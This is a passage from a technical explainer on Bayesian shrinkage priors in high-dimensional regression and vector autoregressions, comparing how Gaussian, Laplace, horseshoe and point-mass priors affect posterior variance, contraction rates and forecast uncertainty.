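A scale near zero can reduce accuracy more when the coefficient changes over time. In a time-varying parameter model, each period adds a random change to the coefficient, and the prior scale applies to the standard deviation of these changes. If that standard deviation is exactly zero, the coefficient stays constant. Huber and colleagues point out that otherwise the changes accumulate, so even a very small standard deviation can allow large movements over time. For example, a standard deviation of 0.01 per period gives the total change over 400 periods a prior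 standard deviation of 0.20.

### How far the bound can fall

V can be arbitrarily close to zero. Reducing τ to 0.01 lowers it to 1/10,200, or about 0.0001. More data also lower it. With 20,000 observations and τ back at 0.05, V is about 0.00005. The lower bound therefore depends on the prior and the sample.

With a fixed sample, however, the smaller τ makes estimates of large coefficients much less accurate. The table shows the results for the running example when all coefficients share the same Gaussian prior.

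| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior variance | Squared error if β is 0 | Average estimate if β is 0.30 | Squared error if β is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 0.29 | 0.0048 |
| 0.14 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 | 0.24 | 0.0068 |
| 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.00056 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 0.006 | 0.087 |

With τ at 0.01, a true coefficient of 0.30 has an average estimate of about 0.006. The posterior standard deviation is 0.01, so the true value is about 30 standard deviations from the average estimate. Even for a coefficient of zero, the posterior is less well calibrated, since its variance is now 51 times the expected squared error instead of three times.

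Polson and Scott (2010) write in *Shrink Globally, Act Locally* that shrinking noise and leaving large signals alone are in "direct conflict" under the Laplace prior. Carvalho and colleagues add that estimating the common scale from the data cannot resolve this conflict, because the estimate has to balance shrinking the noise too little against shrinking the signals too much.

### A separate scale for each coefficient

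A global-local prior eases the conflict by giving coefficient j the prior standard deviation τλⱼ. For fixed scales, its posterior variance is

Vⱼ = 1/(n/σ² + 1/(τ²λⱼ²)).

If τ is 0.01 and λⱼ is 1, the posterior mean is only 2% of the least-squares estimate. If λⱼ is 30, it is 95% of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.28. A coefficient can therefore remain large when the common scale is small, provided the prior gives large local scales enough probability.

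The half-Cauchy distribution in the horseshoe gives a 2% probability to local scales above 30. For the Laplace prior's local scales, that probability is e⁻⁴⁵⁰, effectively zero. Polson and Scott prove that when local variances have exponential or lighter tails, the amount by which a large estimate is shrunk does not fall to zero as the estimate grows. In the running example, the Laplace prior reduces a large estimate by 0.005 divided by the prior's scale. The reduction is 0.10 with a scale of 0.05 but 0.50 with a scale of 0.01, which is more than the estimate of 0.30. With polynomial tails, the reduction does fall to zero as the estimate grows, however small the common scale is. Polson and Scott therefore recommend heavy tails for the local scales and substantial probability near zero for the common scale.

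The next table compares the priors for a small estimate and a large one. The point-mass prior has an inclusion probability of 0.1 and a slab standard deviation of 0.5.

| Prior | Posterior variance for an estimate of 0.05 | Posterior mean for an estimate of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, τ = 0.05 | 0.0017 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian, τ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Laplace, scale 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |
| Horseshoe, τ = 0.071 | 0.0020 | 0.26 |
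| Horseshoe, τ = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Point mass and slab | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

Lowering the horseshoe's common scale from 0.071 to 0.01 cuts the variance for the small estimate by three quarters and barely changes the large estimate. The effect is worse for mid-sized estimates, such as 0.20, whose posterior mean falls from 0.14 to 0.07. In simulations by van der Pas and colleagues with 400 coefficients, the horseshoe's squared error likewise peaked when the non-zero coefficients were about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Shrinking smaller coefficients added less error, and much larger ones were barely shrunk.

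Some variance always remains, because the local scales are unknown and the posterior averages over them:

Var(βⱼ | data) = average of Vⱼ over the scales + variance of the conditional mean across the scales.

The first term is an average of positive numbers, and the second cannot be negative. For the estimate of 0.05, with τ at 0.01 under both priors, the horseshoe leaves about five times as much variance as the Gaussian prior. The horseshoe keeps some probability on large local scales to allow for a large coefficient, which adds uncertainty when the coefficient is small. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) calls the result "approximate sparsity".

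For the horseshoe there is in fact a theorem about this leftover variance, published several years before the economists' papers. Van der Pas and colleagues prove that, for a true coefficient of zero, the average posterior variance is at least of the order of

τ√log(1/τ)

as τ goes to zero, with τ measured in standard errors. *Posterior Concentration Properties of a General Class of Shrinkage Priors* (2014) extends the result to a wider family of continuous priors. The Gaussian variance is close to τ² when τ is small, so halving τ divides it by about four, whereas the horseshoe's falls by a factor of slightly less than two. Both still go to zero with τ. The theorem thus supports the claim that a positive variance remains under a given prior, but it does not establish a fixed limit or any loss in forecasting.

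The last row of the table shows that a point mass does not remove the posterior variance either. About 2% of the draws for the small estimate come from the slab, which gives the posterior a variance of 0.00014. Hauzenberger and colleagues describe a variance of exactly zero as the limiting case in which every draw is zero. In this example, the point mass has the advantage of leaving little variance around the small coefficient while hardly shrinking the large one.

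### When a scale can reach zero

The premise that scales stay positive holds when the researcher gives them a continuous prior and averages over the posterior. It can fail under empirical Bayes, which replaces the common scale with a single estimate from the data. The usual estimate is the τ that makes the observed data most probable. For one coefficient with a Gaussian prior, it satisfies

τ̂² = b² − σ²/n, or zero if this is negative.

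For the estimate of 0.05, b² is 0.0025 and σ²/n is 0.005, so the estimated scale is exactly zero and the posterior has no variance. If several coefficients share the scale, the average of their squared estimates replaces b², and a scale of zero sets them all to zero, including any that matter.

Polson and Scott consider this danger especially acute in sparse problems, while Datta and colleagues call it a potential danger that may be rare. Van der Pas and colleagues note that a researcher can avoid it by keeping the estimated scale at or above one divided by the number of coefficients. This also keeps the posterior variance positive.

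A prior can also shrink coefficients too little. Polson and Scott object to the standard inverse-gamma prior for the common variance because it artificially forces the variance away from zero. In a sparse problem, this leaves more uncertainty about the irrelevant coefficients than the data warrant. They prefer a half-Cauchy prior for the common scale. Its density at zero is positive and finite, so it allows the scale to be close to zero when the data support that, without forcing it there.

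## Which continuous priors come close to exact zeros in theory

A continuous prior leaves some posterior variance around every irrelevant coefficient. With thousands of coefficients, the total depends on how quickly each variance falls as the problem grows. Statisticians have worked this out for many priors, mostly in a simplified problem without correlated predictors. Some continuous priors, including the horseshoe, match a point-mass prior up to a constant factor, while others, including the Bayesian lasso, do far worse.

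### The normal means problem

In the sparse normal means problem, a statistician observes each of p unknown means once, with noise:

yᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ, εᵢ ~ N(0, 1).

At most s of the means are non-zero, and s is small compared with p. The statistician does not know which means are non-zero. Regression with uncorrelated predictors becomes this problem if we divide each least-squares estimate by its standard error. In the running example the standard error is 0.071, so the estimates of 0.05 and 0.30 become observations of 0.7 and 4.2.

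Taking the observations themselves as estimates gives an expected total squared error of p. Someone who knew which means were non-zero could reduce it to s. The usual benchmark lies in between. It is the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case expected squared error that any estimator can achieve. Castillo and van der Vaart (2012), in *Needles and Straw in a Haystack*, quote the classical result that for large p and s, with s/p small, it is approximately

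2s log(p/s),

where log is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 means, of which 10 are non-zero, this is 138, compared with 10,000 for the raw observations.

A simple rule shows where the logarithm comes from. It keeps every observation whose absolute value exceeds t = √(2 log(p/s)), which is 3.7 here, and replaces the rest with zero. Noise alone pushes about two of the 9,990 zero means over the threshold. When a true mean is somewhat below 3.7, its observation usually falls below the threshold too, and replacing it with zero gives a squared error of nearly t², or 13.8. Ten such means give a total squared error of about 138. Song (2020), in *Bayesian Shrinkage towards Sharp Minimaxity*, notes that this rule attains the benchmark, including the constant 2, as p grows.

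The contraction rate is a stricter test, because it concerns the whole posterior. A posterior contracts at rate r if the posterior probability

P(Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² > M r | data)

goes to zero as p grows, where θᵢ⁰ is the true mean and M is a large constant (some theorems need M to grow slowly). The average squared distance between a posterior draw and the truth is the squared error of the posterior mean plus the total posterior variance. A posterior can therefore fail the test because its centre is wrong or because its draws are too spread out. No posterior can beat the minimax rate over all sparse sets of means, so s log(p/s) is the best rate available. Despite the word "contraction", this is an amount of error that increases with p.

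### The benchmark for point masses

Castillo and van der Vaart study a prior that draws the number of non-zero means, picks their positions at random and draws their values from a slab. All other means are exactly zero. They prove that two conditions together are enough for the posterior to contract at the minimax rate. The first is that the prior for the number of non-zero means falls off exponentially, but not so fast that the true number becomes too improbable. The second is that the tails of the slab are at least as heavy as those of a Laplace distribution.

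The ordinary spike-and-slab prior is a special case, and its prior inclusion probability q should be of order s/p. Banerjee and colleagues note that setting q to a constant divided by p, which does not require knowing s, gives the slightly slower rate s log p. A fixed q of 0.5 is a bad choice for sparse problems because, with 100 coefficients, the prior probability that all are zero is below 10⁻³⁰.

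A point mass at zero doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because the slab matters too. A Gaussian slab with variance 1 halves every observation it accounts for, so it turns an observation of 20 into an estimate of 10. The squared error for that mean is then about 100, compared with a minimax benchmark of 13.8 per non-zero mean. A wider Gaussian slab has the same problem at larger means. Castillo and van der Vaart prove that Gaussian slabs give a slower rate when the true means are far from zero.

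### The Bayesian lasso

For the Laplace prior, let λ be one over the prior's scale, with the scale measured in standard errors. The recommended λ in lasso theory is about √(2 log p), which is 4.3 for p = 10,000 means. If every mean is zero, the lasso with this λ correctly sets all 10,000 estimates to zero in about 84% of samples.

The posterior draws are much less accurate. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) proves that, if all the means are zero, the total squared distance of the draws from the truth is at least of order p/λ². The minimax rate in this case is log p. With p = 10,000 and λ = 10, the lower bound is 100 and the minimax rate is about 9, up to constants.

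The prior variance of each mean is 2/λ², or 0.02 when λ is 10, and a single observation with variance 1 hardly changes it. For ten thousand means, these variances add up to 200. When λ is 4.3, the total is about 1,000, even though the lasso estimate usually solves the same problem perfectly. For this reason the paper calls the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification".

Raising λ shrinks the total but also moves every large observation towards zero by about λ. The table shows both effects for 10,000 means.

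| λ | Total squared distance of draws if all means are zero | Squared error from shrinking one large mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | about 1,000 | 18 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 33 | 18 | 1,090 |

The ratio p/λ² doesn't fall to log p until λ reaches about 33, and by then a single large mean adds more error than the posterior variance of all 10,000 means did at the start. With s large means, the total is roughly 2p/λ² + sλ². The minimum is 2√(2ps), which is 894 for ten large means, compared with the benchmark of 138. The gap widens as p grows, because √(ps) increases much faster than s log(p/s).

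### Estimating the common scale

Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian shrinkage*, prove that estimating λ from the data by giving it a prior does not solve this problem for a broad class of priors on the common scale, including the half-Cauchy. They consider a single non-zero mean whose square grows faster than log p. Under the Laplace prior, the posterior probability of being within √(log p) of the truth goes to zero, whereas under a suitable point-mass prior it rises. They prove a similar failure for Gaussian priors with one common variance.

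Their argument is that a posterior cannot settle near the truth if the prior gave that neighbourhood far too little probability compared with a larger region around it, because data can only raise the probability of a region so far. With one non-zero mean, the Laplace prior gives a small neighbourhood of the truth a probability of at most e^(−C√p), where C is a constant. For p = 10,000, this bound is e^(−100C). Under a suitable point-mass prior, the corresponding exponent depends on the number and size of the non-zero means but not on p.

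Bhattacharya and colleagues conjecture that other priors fail in the same way if their local variances have exponential tails, given mild conditions near zero. The conditions near zero matter because some priors with exponential tails do reach the minimax rate.

### Mass near zero and heavy tails

The most general positive result comes from van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber (2015), in *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem*. They give each mean a normal prior with its own variance u, which already includes the common scale, and ask which distributions for u lead to the minimax rate. For the zero means, it is enough that

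P(u > (s/p) log(p/s)) ≤ C s/p

for some constant C. With 10 non-zero means out of 10,000, the cut-off is 0.0069 and s/p is one in a thousand. Nearly every mean must therefore have a tiny prior variance, while roughly one in a thousand may have a large one. Even if all 10,000 variances were right at the cut-off, they would add up to only 69, which is s log(p/s).

The horseshoe does not quite meet this requirement, but it satisfies a weaker one that allows more intermediate variances, as long as their density falls at least as fast as u^(−3/2). For the non-zero means, the density of u must not fall faster than exponentially, and the prior must give large variances a probability of at least some power of s/p. These conditions are close to necessary. Relaxing the limit on intermediate variances even slightly admits at least one prior that misses the minimax rate.

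Exponential tails can be harmless, as with the normal-gamma prior, which gives u a gamma distribution. With a shape parameter of 1, it is the Laplace prior. With a shape parameter of 0.001 and a rate of ½, it puts more than 99% of the prior probability on variances below 0.007. Its tail is still exponential, but it moves a large observation by only about 1. This adds about 1 to the squared error for each large mean, however many zero means there are.

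Tails can also be too heavy for a given scale. Van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber simulated up to 1,000 means, 10 of them non-zero, and included a prior whose variances have a density that falls like u^(−1.1). They set its common scale τ to s/p, which is 0.01 in the largest problem, but this still leaves about 40% of the prior probability on variances above 1. The squared error grew faster than the minimax rate for this prior and the Laplace prior, but not for the horseshoe and normal-gamma priors. Song's results imply that tails this heavy are acceptable with a far smaller scale, such as (s/p)⁶.

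A prior without a point mass at zero can achieve the same posterior contraction rate as one with it, provided it puts enough probability very close to zero and has tails heavy enough to leave large means nearly unchanged. Its density need not be infinite at zero. Paul and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Posterior Contraction Rate and Asymptotic Bayes Optimality*, obtain almost the same rate for a broad class of heavy-tailed priors, many of which have no sharp peak at zero.

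The assumptions behind some of the positive results need a closer look. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose the Dirichlet–Laplace prior, which divides a fixed total among the local scales so that only a few can be large. It reaches the minimax rate, but Song points out that the proof assumes the overall size of the true means is at most √s (log p)². Under that assumption, an estimator that sets every mean to zero also comes within logarithmic factors of the minimax rate.

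### How the global scale must depend on sparsity

The horseshoe's scale τ must be small enough to keep the total leftover variance within s log(p/s). As described in the previous section, each zero mean contributes leftover variance of order τ√log(1/τ), so the total is of order pτ√log(1/τ). Ignoring constants, the limit is 69 with 10 non-zero means out of 10,000. The total is about 26 when τ is 0.001, 64 when τ is 0.0026, and nearly 600 when τ is 0.032.

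In earlier work, van der Pas and colleagues prove that the horseshoe posterior contracts at the minimax rate if τ is s/p or a higher power of it. With τ = s/p, the worst-case error of the posterior mean is at most twice the benchmark. They conclude that the infinite peak "mimics the point mass well enough". A larger τ, such as √(s/p), can leave too much variance, while a much smaller one can make the posterior too narrow around some non-zero means. They recommend τ = (s/p)√log(p/s), and *Asymptotic Minimaxity, Optimal Posterior Concentration and Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Horseshoe-type Priors* (2015) recommends the same for a wider family of priors.

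If 5 of the 100 predictors in the running example matter, the recommended τ is 0.087 standard errors, or 0.006 in the original units. The horseshoe with τ = 0.071 in the earlier tables is therefore much too wide for a problem that sparse.

The right scale depends on the prior. If the density of the local variances falls like u^(−a−1), *Posterior Concentration Properties of a General Class of Shrinkage Priors* recommends raising the horseshoe's value to the power 1/(2a), for a between ½ and 1. Han (2026), in *Higher-Order Risk Comparisons of Oracle-Calibrated Global–Local Priors*, proves that the exponent on s/p must be exactly 1/(2a) for the posterior mean to match the benchmark including its constant. The table gives suitable scales up to constants, with the values for 10 non-zero means out of 10,000. The horseshoe+ is a horseshoe variant with a slightly heavier tail, and the half-t prior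 replaces the horseshoe's half-Cauchy distribution of the local scales with a lighter-tailed one.

| Prior | Parameter | Suitable order | Value if s/p is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass and slab | inclusion probability | s/p | 0.001 |
| Horseshoe | τ | (s/p)√log(p/s) | 0.0026 |
| Horseshoe+ | τ | (s/p)/√log(p/s) | 0.0004 |
| Normal-gamma | shape | (s/p)√log(p/s) | 0.0026 |
| Half-t, 2 degrees of freedom | τ | √((s/p) log(p/s)) | 0.083 |

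A forecaster rarely knows s, but can instead set τ to the share of observations above √(2 log p), choose the τ between 1/p and 1 that makes the data most probable, or give τ a prior on a suitable interval. Paul and Chakrabarti prove that all three methods lead to a rate of s log p for large classes of priors. With 10 non-zero means out of 10,000, that is 92 instead of 69, so not knowing the sparsity raises the rate only modestly. Without such an adjustment, a continuous prior can easily be far too wide.

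### From separate means to regression

Correlated predictors make the problem harder, especially when there are more predictors than observations, because the prior then has to give very little probability to all the wrong sets of coefficients that fit the sample perfectly. Song and Liang (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression*, show that suitable continuous priors can manage this. With n observations, p predictors and s non-zero coefficients, the posterior concentrates within a distance of order

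√(s log p / n)

of the true coefficients. This is close to the minimax rate and matches the rate for spike-and-slab priors.

Song and Liang's condition on the prior is strict. Each coefficient must have a prior probability of less than 1/p of lying further from zero than about √(s log p / n)/p, measured in units of the noise standard deviation. With n = 500 observations, p = 1,000 predictors and s = 5 non-zero coefficients, that distance is about 0.0003, and on average fewer than one of 1,000 coefficients drawn from the prior would lie beyond it. The prior must also be reasonably flat and not too thin around the true non-zero values. Priors with polynomial tails can satisfy these requirements if their scale is small enough, and so can a mixture of two normal distributions with a very narrow spike. Song and Liang add that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that a prior moderately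 concentrated around zero also works well in practice.

The theory also requires that the predictors be bounded, that s log p be small compared with n, and that no small group of predictors be close to collinear. The last assumption is doubtful for the highly correlated lags in a vector autoregression (VAR). The proven results are stronger here for point-mass priors. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* shows that, with certain point-mass priors, the fitted values are nearly as accurate as possible whatever the correlations among the predictors. Song and Liang's result for fitted values under continuous priors still assumes the restriction on collinearity, though these priors may also work without it.

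More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) uses the horseshoe+ in a regression with several outcomes and non-Gaussian errors, and obtains the same rate as is known for Gaussian errors. *Asymptotic Minimax Estimation under Global-Local Priors* (2026) allows for an unknown noise variance but leaves the extension to regression open.

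### Constants and realistic sizes

Two priors with the same rate can differ considerably in accuracy, because a rate leaves out constant factors. Song's upper bound on the squared distance of the draws depends on how fast the prior's tails fall. The bound is nearly six times the minimax benchmark for tails like the horseshoe's, and it approaches the benchmark only for much heavier tails. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

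The formulas also become accurate very slowly. Han gives the next term in the minimax risk, which is

−2√2 s √(L log L), where L = log(p/s).

With 10 non-zero means out of 10,000, the second term subtracts 103 from the leading term of 138, so the approximation is not much use for numerical estimates. Han proves that the horseshoe has a smaller worst-case error than the horseshoe+ once L is large enough, when each has its best scale. But in the numerical calculations, the horseshoe+ was better until L reached about 9, which corresponds to one non-zero mean in 8,000, and few forecasting problems are that sparse.

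Bhattacharya and colleagues compared several priors in simulations of moderate size. In one experiment, 20 of 200 means were equal to 7 and the rest were zero. The average total squared error of the posterior median was 99.5 for the Bayesian lasso, 49.4 for a point-mass prior and 35.6 for the horseshoe. The horseshoe probably beat the point-mass prior because that prior's slab, a standard Laplace distribution, pulls each large observation toward zero by about 1 and so adds roughly 20 to the total error. Another experiment had 1,000 means, with ten equal to 10, ninety equal to a smaller value and the rest zero. When the smaller value was 7, the errors were 493 for the Bayesian lasso and 169 for the horseshoe. When it was 2, the Bayesian lasso was slightly better, at 299 against 307, because signals that weak are hard to tell from noise and heavy tails no longer help.

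All of these results also assume sparsity. The benchmark 2s log(p/s) applies when s/p is close to zero, so it is not a guide to dense models, in which most coefficients are small but non-zero.

### Rates without a selected model

A continuous prior that matches the best rate still does not select a set of predictors. Under a point-mass prior, every possible set has a posterior probability. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* proves that, under certain conditions, the probability of the true set approaches 1 if the non-zero coefficients are large enough to detect. With a continuous prior, the researcher has to apply a threshold after estimation. Song and Liang prove that this can also recover the true set, with a threshold equal to the width of the narrow band in which their prior concentrates.

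## How leftover uncertainty about many coefficients adds up in a forecast

In the running example, one coefficient near zero adds 0.0017 to the variance of a forecast whose error variance is 1. A large model has hundreds of such coefficients, and their contributions add up. The total depends mostly on whether the researcher tightens the prior as the model grows.

### The two parts of the predictive variance

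Let x hold the values of the predictors at the time of the forecast, and let V be the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients. The future outcome is x′β + ε. If σ² is known,

Var(y_new | data) = σ² + x′Vx.

The second part, x′Vx, comes from uncertainty about the coefficients and depends on the predictors' values. A predictor at its mean, which is zero here, adds nothing to the forecast. Doubling every value of x quadruples x′Vx.

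With a Gaussian prior and τ = 0.05, each coefficient has a posterior variance of 1/600 and the covariances are zero, so the variance added to the forecast, x′Vx, is the sum of the squared predictor values divided by 600. Each squared value averages 1, so the added variance averages p/600 for p predictors, which is 0.017 for 10, 0.17 for 100 and 0.33 for 200. If all 100 predictors are two standard deviations from their means, as might happen in a crisis, the added variance is 0.67.

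This extra width is correct if the coefficients vary as the prior assumes. If all 100 coefficients are actually zero, only part of it is justified. Errors in their estimates add 0.056 to the squared forecast error, so the predictive variance should be about 1.06 but is 1.17. The expected log score is then 0.029 lower than for a forecaster who knows that the coefficients are zero. About 8% of that loss comes from the excess width, and the rest comes from the point forecast. The share from excess width is 0.1% with a single coefficient and 13% with 200.

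### The formula for a conjugate VAR

Hauzenberger and colleagues base their argument on a vector autoregression (VAR) with a conjugate prior, which gives a posterior of the same mathematical form and so allows exact formulas. For a forecast one period ahead, they give the predictive variance as

Var(y_T+1 | data) = [S₁/(s₁ − 2)] × (1 + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼvᵢⱼ).

S₁ is a matrix of squared residuals and their cross-products, including residuals from artificial observations that represent the prior. s₁ is the sample size plus the prior's degrees of freedom, so the first factor estimates the error covariance matrix. In the second factor, the 1 represents the future error and the double sum represents coefficient uncertainty. The x's are the latest values of the lags and the intercept, and the v's are the entries of [X′X + V₀⁻¹]⁻¹, which measure coefficient uncertainty relative to the error variance.

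The divisor s₁ − 2 is right for a single series. With m series, the usual divisor is s₁ − m − 1, the same form as in *Flexible online multivariate regression with variational Bayes and the matrix-variate Dirichlet process* (2016). If s₁ is 220 and there are 20 series, dividing by 218 instead of 199 makes the variance about 9% too small. The mistake does not affect the double sum, on which the argument depends.

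Hauzenberger and colleagues point out that the sum rises with the number of predictors even if the irrelevant ones have small v's, and that a predictor's v is zero only if the model excludes it. They write that this uncertainty could dominate the predictive variance with 1,000 or 10,000 coefficients, but those counts cover the whole system. The forecast of one series uses only the coefficients in its own equation. In the VAR with twenty series and four lags, each equation has 81 of the 1,620 coefficients, and at 1/600 each they add 0.135.

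Coefficient uncertainty builds up faster in forecasts of a total over several periods, because the same coefficient errors affect every period. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the conjugate VAR and approximates the variance of such forecasts by adding up the one-step variances, assuming the errors are independent. With 100 predictors that stay at the same typical values for four quarters, the sum of the one-step variances is 4 × 1.17 = 4.7, while the correct variance is 4 + 16 × 0.17 = 6.7.

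### Effective degrees of freedom

The claim that uncertainty must rise with the number of predictors holds the v's fixed. They change with the prior and the data, however, and a short derivation shows what controls the total. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ², V equals σ²(X′X + cI)⁻¹, where c = σ²/τ² and I is the identity matrix. Averaging x′Vx over the n observations in the sample gives

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ′Vxᵢ = (σ²/n) tr[X(X′X + cI)⁻¹X′] = σ² × df/n,

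where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The quantity df is the effective degrees of freedom. For least squares it is simply the number of predictors. For ridge regression, *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives it as

df = Σⱼ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + c),

where the d's are the singular values of X and each d² measures how much the sample varies in one direction. With uncorrelated predictors every d² is n, so each predictor counts as n/(n + c), which is one third in the example. A hundred predictors therefore count as 33.3, and 33.3/200 is the same 0.17 as before.

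*Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) notes that df/n, the effective degrees of freedom divided by the sample size, can never exceed 1. Averaged over the sample, coefficient uncertainty therefore adds at most σ², the noise variance, however many predictors there are.

That limit does not protect a forecast, because new data can combine the predictors in ways the sample never did. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, works out the average for observations left out of the estimation. Let gᵢ be the contribution of observation i to df, leaving aside the intercept. If the penalty matches the true spread of the coefficients, errors in the estimated coefficients add, on average,

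σ²gᵢ/(1 − gᵢ)

to the squared error of a forecast of observation i from the others. This grows without limit as gᵢ approaches 1. With 1,000 independent predictors, 200 observations and τ still at 0.05, the average of gᵢ is about 0.68 and the added variance for a new observation is about 2.2, more than twice the error variance. With a fixed prior scale, then, Hauzenberger and colleagues are right that coefficient uncertainty can come to dominate.

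### How the prior scale should change with the number of predictors

A fixed scale is an odd assumption for a growing model because it implies that p predictors together explain a variance of pτ², so each new predictor makes the outcome more predictable. With τ = 0.05, the prior implies that 10 predictors explain about 2% of the variation in the outcome, 100 explain 20% and 1,000 explain 71%.

Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, call a sequence of priors "predictively consistent" if the variance explained by the predictors stays bounded and settles at a finite limit as the model grows. Independent normal priors with a fixed variance fail this test. A prior that divides a fixed total among the coefficients passes it. If the total is 0.25, each coefficient has a prior variance of 0.25/p, and the average added variance in the example becomes

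p/(200 + 4p).

| Predictors | Added variance, prior variance fixed at 0.0025 | Added variance, prior variance 0.25/p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.24 |

The last row is for new observations of independent predictors, since 1,000 predictors cannot all be uncorrelated in a sample of 200. The uncertainty in the right-hand column stays below 0.25 however many predictors the researcher adds, because a Gaussian posterior cannot be wider than its prior when σ² is known. With only 10 predictors, the second prior is the looser one.

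The total of 0.25 corresponds to an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.2. If the coefficients come from a common distribution with mean zero, Tipton proves that the best ridge penalty is p(1 − R²)/R². With an R² of 0.2, the penalty is 4p, which is equivalent to a prior variance of 0.25/p. Across 1,920 simulation settings, this penalty's out-of-sample R² was on average 0.016 lower than cross-validation's, and less than 0.01 lower with 250 or more observations. However, Tipton used the true R² in the formula, and a forecaster has to guess it.

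A forecaster can express doubt about that guess with the R2-D2 prior from *Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* (2016). The prior gives R² a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. It sets the sum of the coefficients' prior variances, relative to σ², to R²/(1 − R²) and divides this sum among the coefficients.

Riha and colleagues compared the R2-D2 prior with independent normal priors of variance 1. In one experiment with 100 observations, 30 correlated predictors all mattered and together explained half the variation. As the model grew to include all 30, the log score declined under the normal priors but not under the R2-D2 prior. The result was similar when only 15 of 50 predictors mattered. But the normal priors were very loose, since a variance of 1 for each of 30 uncorrelated predictors implies an R² of about 97%. The experiments are therefore better evidence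 against very loose priors than against fixed priors with a sensible variance.

The horseshoe needs a different adjustment, because it expects a few large coefficients instead of many small ones. Piironen and Vehtari recommend a common scale near

τ₀ = [p₀/(p − p₀)] × σ/√n,

where p₀ is the number of predictors the researcher expects to matter. For 5 relevant predictors, τ₀ is 0.0037 if there are 100 in all and 0.00036 if there are 1,000. The scale falls roughly as 1/p, whereas the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior above falls as 1/√p. Under the prior, the expected effective number of coefficients stays at 5, so for given scales the coefficients add about 5/200 = 0.025 on average. Doubt about the local scales adds more. For correlated predictors, *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (2025) recommends simulating the scales from the prior and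 computing the effective number as a trace with the actual X.

The horseshoe never meets the definition of predictive consistency because its local scales have infinite variance. Those heavy tails also let large coefficients avoid shrinkage. Riha and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict in the R2-D2 prior, where settings that barely shrink very large coefficients violate their condition.

### Estimating the common scale

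The variance that coefficient uncertainty adds to a forecast can be bounded and still be too large. Suppose that all 200 coefficients are zero and the prior variance of each is 0.25/200. Posterior uncertainty about them adds 0.20 to the predictive variance, while errors in the estimates add only 0.04 to the squared forecast error. As the number of predictors grows, the added variance approaches 0.25 and the added error approaches zero. The prior implies an R² of 20%, and its scale, if fixed, cannot be adjusted to fit the data.

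Learning the common scale from the data reduces this excess. With 100 zero coefficients, the average squared estimate should be close to the sampling variance of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0007. A common prior variance much larger than 0.0007 would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data. Across 100 coefficients, a variance of 0.0007 adds up to about 0.07, well below 0.25. For p coefficients and n observations, the total is √(2p)/n, so it grows only with the square root of the number of coefficients.

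The prior on the common scale also has some influence. Gao and You (2026), in *Variance or Standard Deviation?*, compare a prior that is flat on the variance τ² with one that is flat on the standard deviation τ, which favours small scales more. They study many independent noisy measurements whose true means are all weak. As the number of means grows, the total squared error exceeds the sum of the squared means by twice the sampling variance of one measurement under the first prior, and by once that variance under the second. This variance is 0.005 in the running example, so with 100 zero coefficients the two priors would add about 0.01 and 0.005 to the squared forecast error, compared with 0.056 when τ is fixed at 0.05.

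The order can reverse for somewhat stronger signals. In the example with 100 predictors, this happens when the predictors explain a variance of about 0.10. The difference disappears when the signal is strong. Gao and You treat the shape of the prior near zero as a separate choice from its numerical scale, and in this example the scale matters far more. They caution that their exact results do not apply to the horseshoe or the R2-D2 prior.

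### Correlated predictors

Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute much of the excess uncertainty in VARs to highly correlated predictors. Correlation makes individual coefficients less certain, but it can reduce the uncertainty of a forecast.

When the correlation between two predictors increases from 0 to 0.9, with τ = 0.05, the posterior variance of each coefficient rises from 0.0017 to 0.0018, but the average added variance falls from 0.0033 to 0.0027 because the two coefficients acquire a negative covariance. The data provide little information about either coefficient separately but much more about their sum, and a forecast depends mostly on the sum when the predictors move together. The contrast is sharper under least squares, where each coefficient's variance rises fivefold, from 0.005 to 0.026, while the average added variance remains 0.010.

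Coefficient uncertainty adds more to the forecast's uncertainty when the predictors stop moving together. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, it adds 0.0048 under the Gaussian prior and 0.10 under least squares, compared with 0.0026 and 0.005 when both are at 1.

Correlation among predictors also lowers the effective degrees of freedom. Tipton gives an approximation for uncorrelated predictors. It was about twice the true effective number in the worst simulated cases, which had correlated predictors, a few extreme observations and more predictors than observations. Counting predictors can therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty a VAR carries into its forecasts.

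### When the error variance is too small

The discussion so far assumes that σ² is known. In practice the model estimates it from the residuals, and overfitting makes the residuals too small. Hauzenberger and colleagues recognise that a large VAR can therefore understate the error variance while overstating the uncertainty about its coefficients.

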